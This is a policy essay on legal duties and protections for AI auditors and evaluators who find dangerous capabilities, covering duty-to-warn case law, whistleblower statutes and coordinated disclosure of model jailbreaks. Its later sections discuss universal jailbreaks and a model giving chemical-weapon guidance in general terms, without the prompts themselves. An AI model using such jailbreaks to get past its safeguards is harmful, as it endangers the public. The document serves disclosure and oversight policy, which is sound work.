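A defect in a valve is also easier to define than a dangerous capability. Nuclear engineers compare a component with written specifications and a reactor with the safety limits in its licence. Frontier models have no such licence, and each developer writes its own safety thresholds. A duty like Part 21's would work much better if the law itself defined at least a few thresholds.

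### Warning the person at risk

Therapists owe a duty to potential victims, not to a regulator. The duty comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, had told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman who was easy to identify as their daughter. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to hospital, but they released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action and to destroy the psychologist's notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

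The court held that therapists who conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have concluded this by the standards of their profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

AI developers could raise almost the same objections that the therapists' side did. Professional bodies argued that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that some unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives. The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them. The court accepted that confidentiality matters, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It told therapists to disclose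 only what is necessary and to do so discreetly.

One judge, Stanley Mosk, agreed only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence, since their profession had no reliable way to do it. His distinction suits AI, where methods for measuring danger are also immature. A law could punish auditors only for concealing dangers they had recognised.

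An AI evaluator probably doesn't have a *Tarasoff* duty today. American law generally doesn't require people to warn others of danger from a third party, and the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It found no such relationship between Poddar and the police, though they had questioned him. An evaluator's contract with a developer is quite unlike medical treatment.

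A *Tarasoff* duty would not fit the weapons finding anyway. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court held that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified local child and then killed one. A biological weapon also threatens no particular person, so the warning has to go to a public authority. The duty would be far more useful in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because an evaluator who saw the attack in the records would know whom to warn.

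### What a duty would change for AI auditors

A legal duty to alert the authorities would make findings much harder to suppress. A developer could still redact the public report or end the contract, but the government would already know about the danger. Most of the benefit might come before anyone sent a report. In the weapons dispute, the evaluator could tell the developer's staff that it had to inform the government that week, giving them a good reason to take the disagreement to their board.

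A statutory duty to alert the authorities would also give auditors a legal basis for disclosing findings covered by an NDA. OpenAI's published contract terms already allow disclosures that the law requires, which would include these reports.

A permission to report, like the one in section 342, would override an NDA just as a duty would. But an evaluator with only a permission would still have to weigh warning the authorities against keeping the developer's goodwill. If it had a duty, it could truthfully say that it had no choice, and the developer would gain little by switching to another auditor, who would have the same duty.

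Advocates of AI auditing have mostly not proposed a duty to alert the authorities. Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations for building up the field, and none would create such a duty. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen US company auditors since 2002, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. These proposals would make a reporting duty easier to enforce and less risky for auditors to follow. Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice places no direct obligations on outside assurance providers. The clearest support for a duty comes from the two federal drafts of 2026, which would both require auditors to report some dangers to the government.

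### Objections to a duty

Developers might show auditors less if the auditors had to report what they saw. Something similar may have happened in therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states and estimated that requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients confided less or therapists avoided treating the dangerous ones. This is one study of a very different relationship, but it shows that a duty to warn could backfire.

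A duty to alert the authorities is riskier when the developer can refuse the audit. A developer that volunteers for evaluation could stop inviting evaluators, and the public would lose reports like METR's. Under a mandatory audit with a right to see documents, a developer that withheld evidence would break the law. Legislators should therefore start by imposing the duty on auditors who carry out legally required audits, and give voluntary evaluators a protected right to report.

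People will also disagree about what counts as dangerous. A financial auditor can usually look up whether an act is illegal, whereas experts can't yet agree on how much help a model must give a novice before the public is at serious risk. This is a good argument against letting an auditor block a release, but a much weaker one against making it tell the government. The auditor could describe the disagreement in its report and include the developer's reply. The British rules already require auditors to report opinions and possible breaches as well as established facts.

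A false alarm would waste officials' limited time and, if it leaked, could damage a developer's reputation or delay a useful product. If the law punished auditors for staying silent but never for reporting needlessly, they might report everything to protect themselves. Something like this has happened with money laundering in Britain, where banks and other businesses send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity a year. AI auditors could not send nearly that many, because there are few of them and few frontier developers. Keeping reports confidential would also limit the harm to a developer that turned out to be right.

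The most serious practical problem is that the government might not know what to do with a report. The FCA failed to act on warnings about LCF, even though it was an established regulator that dealt with financial firms every day. Few officials could judge a dispute about a biological weapons test, and the state emergency agencies that receive incident reports in California and Illinois are unlikely to employ many of them. Requiring auditors to report to an office that can't understand or act on their findings would mainly create paperwork. It could even make matters worse if a developer cited the government's silence as evidence that its model was safe.

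### What a law would have to settle

The trigger matters most. A good one would be a reasonable belief that a model may create a catastrophic risk, as the state laws define it, and that the developer's safeguards may be inadequate. It should not require an illegal act, as section 10A does, or an imminent catastrophe, as Anthropic's draft apparently does. This broader trigger would cover the weapons finding but exclude most minor faults. The trigger should also cover a developer that misleads the public about such a risk.

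The report should go to a body with technical staff, such as CAISI in the United States or the AI Office in the EU. CAISI would need a way to pass urgent cases to someone with legal power over the developer. If the danger threatens an identifiable organisation, the auditor should have to warn that organisation too, or make sure the developer has.

A reasonable deadline would be seventy-two hours, counted from when the auditor forms its belief. Anthropic's draft counts from the end of the assessment instead. The deadline should be shorter if the developer is about to release the model. The first report could contain just the conclusion, the main reasons for it and the developer's objections. Officials could ask for transcripts later, under secure conditions.

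Auditors should tell the board about a dangerous finding no later than they tell the government, because the board can stop a release faster than most regulators can. If an auditor suspected the directors of concealing something, it could go to officials first, as British law allows. Giving the board time to act first, as Section 10A does, is fairer to companies, but it suits false accounts better than a model that thousands of people could misuse on the day it is released.

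Auditors who report in good faith should be immune from claims for breach of contract and any other private lawsuit over the report. A developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. US securities rules partly address this problem. According to the GAO, a listed company must promptly disclose that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed, and must describe certain recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule could require an AI developer to notify the government and send the auditor a copy, so that the auditor could correct a misleading account.

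An auditor that recognises a danger and conceals it should face heavy penalties, which could include losing its right to conduct audits. An honest mistake should not carry the same penalties.

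## What protects a person who discloses a finding without permission?

No law yet requires an AI auditor to alert the authorities. Someone who does so against a developer's wishes therefore has to rely mainly on whistleblower laws, which forbid retaliation against people who report wrongdoing and, in some places, danger. Most of these laws protect employees from their own employer, so they protect a safety researcher at a developer much better than one at an outside evaluator.

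A researcher who works for an evaluator could face retaliation from both the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator might fire the researcher to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer might sue for breach of the NDA or end the evaluator's access to its models. A law that restrains only the researcher's employer would not stop the developer from doing either.

| Law or proposal | What people can report | To whom, outside the company | Main remedies | Does it protect an evaluator's staff? |
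|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | The state Attorney General and federal authorities | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Probably not |
| New York's general law | An employer's breaches of law, and practices that seriously endanger the public | Public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Rarely, because the model isn't their employer's |
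| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, back pay | Perhaps, if the developer is a listed company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failures to respond to a danger | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay | From the evaluator, but not from the developer |
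| Great American AI Act (draft) | Breaches of federal law, and perhaps dangers | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay | From the evaluator, but not from the developer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act | National authorities and the AI Office, and sometimes the public | Vary by country | Yes, from both |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Certain regulators, and sometimes the public | Compensation | From the evaluator, but not from the developer |

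### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the current interest in AI whistleblowers began with a dispute in May 2024. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements promising never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

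The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They complained, in a passage quoted by the legal research institute LawAI, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

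OpenAI's policy now recognises its employees' right to report to government agencies, and California has banned contracts that stop certain employees from doing so. But employees still have a lot of money at stake. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures suggesting that equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of Anthropic engineers' pay. Courts have not settled whether an employee who suffers retaliation can recover unvested equity.

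An evaluator's staff don't usually have a stake like this in the developer. The developer still has leverage over them, because their employer needs access to the developer's next model.

### California protects some of the developer's own staff

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. A frontier developer must not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports, with reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The developer also must not make or enforce a contract that prevents such a report, so a gag clause in an exit agreement could not stop a covered employee from going to the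 Attorney General.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could include most people whose work relates to safety, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but legislators removed that protection, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. LawAI considers the omission serious because frontier companies often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations.

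LawAI concludes that evaluation providers get no protection either. An evaluator's researchers could argue that they are covered, because the definition refers to "an employee" without saying that the developer must be the employer, and their job is to assess risk. If a court agreed, a developer could not use an NDA to stop them from reporting to the Attorney General. But it would be risky for an evaluator to rely on this argument. The chapter requires developers to notify all covered employees of their rights, which makes little sense if some of them work elsewhere, and the removal of contractors also suggests that the definition covers only the developer's own employees.

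In the hypothetical dispute over a biological weapons finding, a safety employee at the developer who agreed with the evaluator could therefore warn the Attorney General, even though SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the finding. The evaluator's researcher could not safely do the same, but could share the evidence with the developer's safety staff, which an NDA normally allows, and one of them could take it to the state. The warning would then depend on an employee who could lose their job and perhaps a great deal of equity.

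An employee who sues must show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. The state penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

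Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the employee, which may be easy if few people can use the channel.

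California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, including those who work for evaluators. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for employees of frontier companies. The law protects employees who report illegal activity to the government, and its wording doesn't require their own employer to be the one breaking the law. An evaluator in California probably could not fire a researcher for reporting that a developer had lied about catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it wouldn't stop the developer from suing.

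### Illinois and New York

From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to provide an anonymous channel with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports. California already requires this, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirement as going beyond California's approach. Covered employees in Illinois can also use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Since 2025, the Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, that their employer's practices pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

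New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, partly makes up for this. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors, and covers substantial and specific dangers to the public. As LawAI notes, a serious danger to one person can be enough, whereas the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53 require a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. A freelance red-teamer may therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

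Neither state's general law helps an evaluator's staff much, because both concern the employer's own activities, policies or practices. An evaluator's researcher who reports a dangerous model is usually reporting on another company.

### Older federal laws that can protect outsiders

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, but some older federal laws protect people whether or not they work for the developer. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual is not liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an evaluator's researcher as fully as the developer's own employee. It may not protect the evaluator as an organisation, because the provision refers to individuals. The developer might also still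 sue for breach of contract, because the immunity is from trade secret claims.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 deals with contracts more directly. It prohibits anyone from impeding an individual's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues emphasise that a company can break the rule even if it deters nobody. The individual does not have to be an employee. In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that had discouraged its clients from approaching the SEC. A developer that used an NDA to stop an evaluator's researcher from telling the SEC about misleading statements to investors would risk a similar penalty. However, the penalty would go to the government, and the rule would not get a dismissed researcher their job back.

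The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of Enron, might protect someone who discloses a finding without permission. It prohibits listed companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether the Act protected a contractor's employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were subject to the Act but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Zang said his employer had fired him after he raised concerns about inaccuracies in a document for the SEC.

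The court ruled that the Act protects contractors' employees. It pointed out that Congress had been worried about Enron's outside accountants and lawyers as well as its staff, since the outsiders were well placed to notice the fraud and had reason to fear losing business if they reported it. AI evaluators are in a similar position.

*Lawson* matters more to AI now that Anthropic is a listed company. Suppose a METR employee told the SEC that Anthropic had misled shareholders about a dangerous finding. If METR counts as Anthropic's contractor, it could not lawfully fire the employee for this. The employee might also have a claim against Anthropic if the company had pressed METR to fire them, because the Labor Department's regulations cover people whose employment a listed company could affect. However, an evaluator that takes no payment may not be a contractor, and the Supreme Court did not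 settle how far the protection extends. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employment, so it would not prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access.

Protection also depends on what the person reports. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or breaches of other federal laws on fraud against shareholders, but it doesn't cover reports of danger alone. In the weapons dispute, the law might protect a researcher if a listed developer had told investors that no outside tester had raised serious concerns. If the developer had disclosed the concern accurately and released the model anyway, there would probably be no fraud to report.

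A separate law protects employees of federal contractors, including when they disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It might protect someone at a developer that sells AI to the government, or a researcher at an evaluator under contract to CAISI. But a court might require the danger to be connected to the government contract.

### The bills before Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that deals with labour. The next month, 22 groups endorsed it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections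 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. Neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company. They can report breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill protects more people and a wider range of reports than California's law does.

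A whistleblower who won would get their job back with double back pay and compensation for other losses. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. Otherwise, whistleblowers might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly, and a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. In the weapons dispute, for example, the developer's scientists did respond to the finding, by examining it and disagreeing. A whistleblower could have to show that the scientists' judgement was unreasonable, even though the purpose of telling officials was to get an independent opinion.

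The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for their work, so it would only partly protect an evaluator's staff. An evaluator that fired a researcher for going to Congress would be liable, but a developer that retaliated against that researcher would not. A freelance tester whom the developer pays directly would have full protection.

Section 113 of the draft by Obernolte and Trahan has the same weakness, even though another part of the draft would create a profession of licensed AI auditors. The section also defines an "AI violation" more narrowly, as a breach of federal law. It refers to disclosures under the law for federal employees, which covers substantial and specific dangers, but it is unclear whether this would protect someone at a private company. The draft's limit on state AI laws might also block SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which could leave some employees with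 an uncertain right to report dangers instead of a clear one.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive suits evaluators much better. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, volunteers and the staff of a company's suppliers. It can also protect an organisation connected to the whistleblower, and it counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation. A developer could therefore break the law by ending an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's researchers had gone to the authorities. The researcher would not be liable under an NDA or trade secret law if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

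The Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. People can report to national authorities or directly to the AI Office, which opened an online channel in November 2025, before the protections applied. The channel accepts anonymous reports, and officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is.

Whistleblowers also have more rules to cite in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so releasing a model with inadequate safeguards against weapons misuse could itself be a breach. The Directive covers reports of reasonable suspicions, and of conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. A researcher in Paris could probably report the weapons finding to the AI Office with protection. A researcher in California would find that much harder, because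 the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which American courts don't apply to a dismissal in California.

In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who makes a disclosure if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law. That would cover the weapons finding. The Act also cancels any term in a worker's agreement with their employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. It doesn't cancel such terms in the evaluator's NDA with the developer, so the evaluator would have to rely on the courts' public interest exception to confidentiality.

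### Why the press is a riskier audience

Most American whistleblower laws for private-sector employees list who can receive a protected report, and journalists aren't on the lists. Boeing fired two internal auditors after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, even though a news story might have led the government to investigate. The trade secret immunity and the SEC's rule don't cover conversations with reporters either.

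US law sometimes lets federal employees go directly to the public, though Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented for the law to let employees do so. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were endangering the public. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court found that at least one of her statements was a protected disclosure of a danger to public safety. The law she relied on doesn't apply to private companies.

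It makes sense to favour disclosure to officials over disclosure to journalists, because officials can demand the developer's evidence and keep dangerous details secret, and a mistaken report to them does less harm than a mistaken headline. But these reasons depend on officials acting on the warning, which they don't always do.

The EU Directive protects a whistleblower who goes public after the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects immediate public disclosure if the whistleblower reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to officials would lead to retaliation or achieve little. British law also protects disclosures to the press under strict conditions. Gitau and colleagues propose similar rules for the American bill, with an exception for classified information. Under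 their proposal, a researcher who had warned officials about the weapons finding and received no adequate response could tell the public that the danger existed.

### A danger that breaks no rule

American law protects people least when a model is dangerous but its release is legal. The laws most likely to help a researcher who works for an evaluator, such as the trade secret immunity, Sarbanes-Oxley and California's section 1102.5, require a suspected violation of law. Most of the laws that cover reports of danger without a suspected violation protect only people who work for the developer.

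A researcher in the weapons dispute could look for a violation by the developer, such as ignoring its own safety framework, misleading the public about a catastrophic risk or telling investors a half-truth. But if the developer had described the evaluator's concern accurately and explained in good faith why it disagreed, it would probably have committed none of these violations. The researcher would then have less protection for reporting the possible catastrophe than if the developer had lied about it.

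Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also treat the developer as an employer if its contract lets it influence that person's or organisation's work. If the words about failing to respond were also removed, an evaluator could report to officials any substantial and specific danger.

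Courts have applied that standard before. In *Chambers*, the judges considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The harm from a biological weapon is plainly serious enough, so the argument would be about likelihood. The evaluator would need a reasonable belief, not proof.

The amendment would still leave evaluators dependent on developers for future work. If a developer cut off access halfway through a test, days after a report to the government, a court could easily see the connection. If the developer instead chose a different evaluator for its next model, retaliation would be much harder to prove.

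## Can the disclosure rules of computer security work for AI findings?

Whistleblower laws mostly help people after a company has punished them for speaking. Computer security relies more on coordinated disclosure, a routine that many companies and outside researchers accept. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. The researcher often has no contract with the maker and doesn't need its permission.

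The disclosure rules of computer security work fairly well for AI findings that a developer can fix, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They are harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because the developer may have nothing to fix.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical disclosure has five steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the vendor (the product's maker) enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
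2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it.
3. The vendor writes a fix, sometimes with the researcher's help.
4. The vendor releases the fix, or the researcher's deadline expires.
5. The researcher publishes the details.

If a flaw affects several vendors, a neutral coordinator can deal with all of them. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says the center tries to verify each report and may decline to help, for example because the flaw is minor or the center lacks the staff. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and starts planning publication.

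Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, gives vendors more time than CERT/CC does. The terms below come from Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| | Google Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 90 days after the report | 45 days after the report |
| If the vendor fixes the flaw in time | Publishes details 30 days after the fix | Still publishes at 45 days |
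| If the vendor needs longer | Up to 14 more days, if a fix is nearly ready | Negotiable, for example if an industry standard has to change |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | Probably sooner than 45 days |

If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the vendor has no fix by day 90, and none is coming within the next two weeks, Project Zero publishes them on day 90.

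Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product has the flaw and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) described this as a trial, and it was still running in November 2026. Project Zero's list then included several flaws it had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Deadlines exist because vendors were slow without them. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, so customers can be in danger even if the researcher tells nobody else. By July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and published only 95 of them without a fix. These are Google's own figures, and we can't tell from them how many flaws vendors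 would have fixed promptly anyway. But Project Zero says one vendor's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years.

If a vendor rejects a report or refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. CERT/CC publishes the vendor's objections alongside its own findings.

The same approach would also work for the hypothetical dispute over a biological weapons finding. If the developer's staff are right that the test measured only textbook knowledge, the developer has little safety reason to stop the evaluator from publishing its conclusion. The evaluator's NDA may still forbid publication, but a future contract could adopt Project Zero's rule.

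### A jailbreak can be fixed, but a capability often can't

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many kinds of harmful request. An outsider can report a jailbreak, the developer can train a filter to catch it, and the outsider can then check whether it still works. This is in one respect easier than fixing ordinary software, because most people use frontier models over the internet and the developer can update the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install anything.

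The fix may not last, though, because a slightly different wording may still work. A model's answers also vary, so a tester has to measure how often the jailbreak succeeds instead of trying it once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer might block a reported technique in days and still need years to make its model robust.

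Publishing an unfixed jailbreak is also riskier than publishing an unfixed software flaw. Project Zero argues that its publications barely help attackers, because it usually reveals only one part of a longer attack, and completing the attack takes skill. A jailbreak can be text that anyone can paste into a chat window. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher should publish the jailbreak's existence and severity but not its wording.

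When a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can strengthen safeguards, restrict access or cancel the release. But it may not be able to remove the capability without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology or software. Rival models may have the same capability, or gain it within months. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, people can run copies on their own computers, and nobody can recall those copies.

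Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that works on two companies' released models. On the same day, the evaluator in the weapons dispute reports its finding to the developer, which plans to release the model in 30 days. Both follow ordinary security practice, with CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and Project Zero's early announcement for the jailbreak.

| Day | Jailbreak | Weapons capability |
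|---|---|---|
| 0 | A coordinator receives the report and tells both developers | The evaluator tells the developer, whose staff dispute the result |
| 7 | The coordinator announces that a flaw exists, without details | Nobody outside the two organisations knows |
| 20 | Both developers have new filters, but a variant still defeats one | The two sides still disagree about what the test measured |
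| 30 | Both filters pass a second test | The developer releases the model |
| 45 | The coordinator publishes a general account | The deadline expires, 15 days after the release |
| 110 | The researcher tests newer models for the same weakness | A rival publishes the weights of a model with a similar capability |

It makes sense to count the deadline for the jailbreak from the day of the report, because the developer uses that time to write a fix. For the capability, other people have to do much of the work, such as repeating the test, checking rival models and preparing defences, and they can't start until someone tells them. A deadline for a capability should therefore fall well before the planned release, and the first report should go to some of these people as well as the developer.

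### Warning those who can mount a defence

Joe O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed such a system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software. Developers, evaluators and others would report evidence of such capabilities to a central coordinator, voluntarily or as required by law. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the government agencies and companies that could analyse the danger and respond.

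In the weapons dispute, the coordinator could ask government biologists to examine the test, and could tell companies that make DNA to order that they may need to screen customers more carefully. If the model were good at hacking instead, the defenders would include software vendors, who could fix their products before criminals got access to the model.

The main advantage of having a coordinator pass reports to defenders, compared with ordinary coordinated disclosure, is that defenders don't have to wait for the developer to agree that the danger is real. But a coordinator that only passes on reports can't delay a release, and some defences, such as new vaccines, may take years to develop. A central collection of evidence about the most dangerous capabilities would also attract spies.

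Security researchers disagree about how widely to share a warning before publication. CERT/CC may warn outside experts, vendors whose products aren't vulnerable, and critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk. Project Zero normally tells only the organisation responsible for the fix, because it has found that wider sharing leads to leaks and slower repairs. This caution makes sense when one company can fix the problem, but less so when an AI model has a capability that its developer can't remove. Even then, the coordinator could at first share only a conclusion and keep the test transcripts to itself.

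Congress has not created this coordinator. A federal order required developers to report red-team results, which could have supplied much of the coordinator's evidence, but the order ended in January 2025. The EU's AI Office receives developers' risk reports, but mainly to enforce the AI Act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they want the public to know how much the companies use it.

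Anthropic tried something close to the proposal in 2026. In April it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with additional safeguards.

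Defenders therefore had about two months' head start, but Anthropic chose which ones got it, and organisations outside the programme had to wait. The approach also suits hacking better than biology. A model that can attack software can often help repair it, but giving hospitals early access to a model that can help with a biological weapon would not make their patients immune to that weapon.

### Where people can report jailbreaks now

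According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both tested frontier models, an outsider who discovers a serious jailbreak usually has no reliable way to report it. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit. Gleave sits on METR's board and runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

An August 2026 comparison of how the largest US developers handle reports found that several ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but most covered only conventional security problems such as stolen data. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table combines this comparison with the terms that Anthropic posted in May 2026 for its general security bounty.

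| Programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Who can take part? | When can a researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Yes | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Yes | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Yes, for Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
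| Anthropic's general security bounty | No, but it gives an email address for them | Researchers who follow its rules | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Security programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), where they exist | No | Varies | No terms for jailbreaks |

The NDAs in the weapons bounties are stricter than an ordinary disclosure deadline in computer security, because they have no end date. They make no exception for telling a government, and it is unclear whether a researcher can warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Evaluators working under contract face similar restrictions but get access that the public doesn't have, whereas a bounty hunter may give up the right to speak in return for only the chance of a reward. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of an NDA before they report a flaw.

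Researchers who won't sign have few alternatives. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique that produced it. This is a small sample, and a developer may act on a report without answering it. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone has read the report, and may decide that posting the jailbreak online is the only way to get it fixed.

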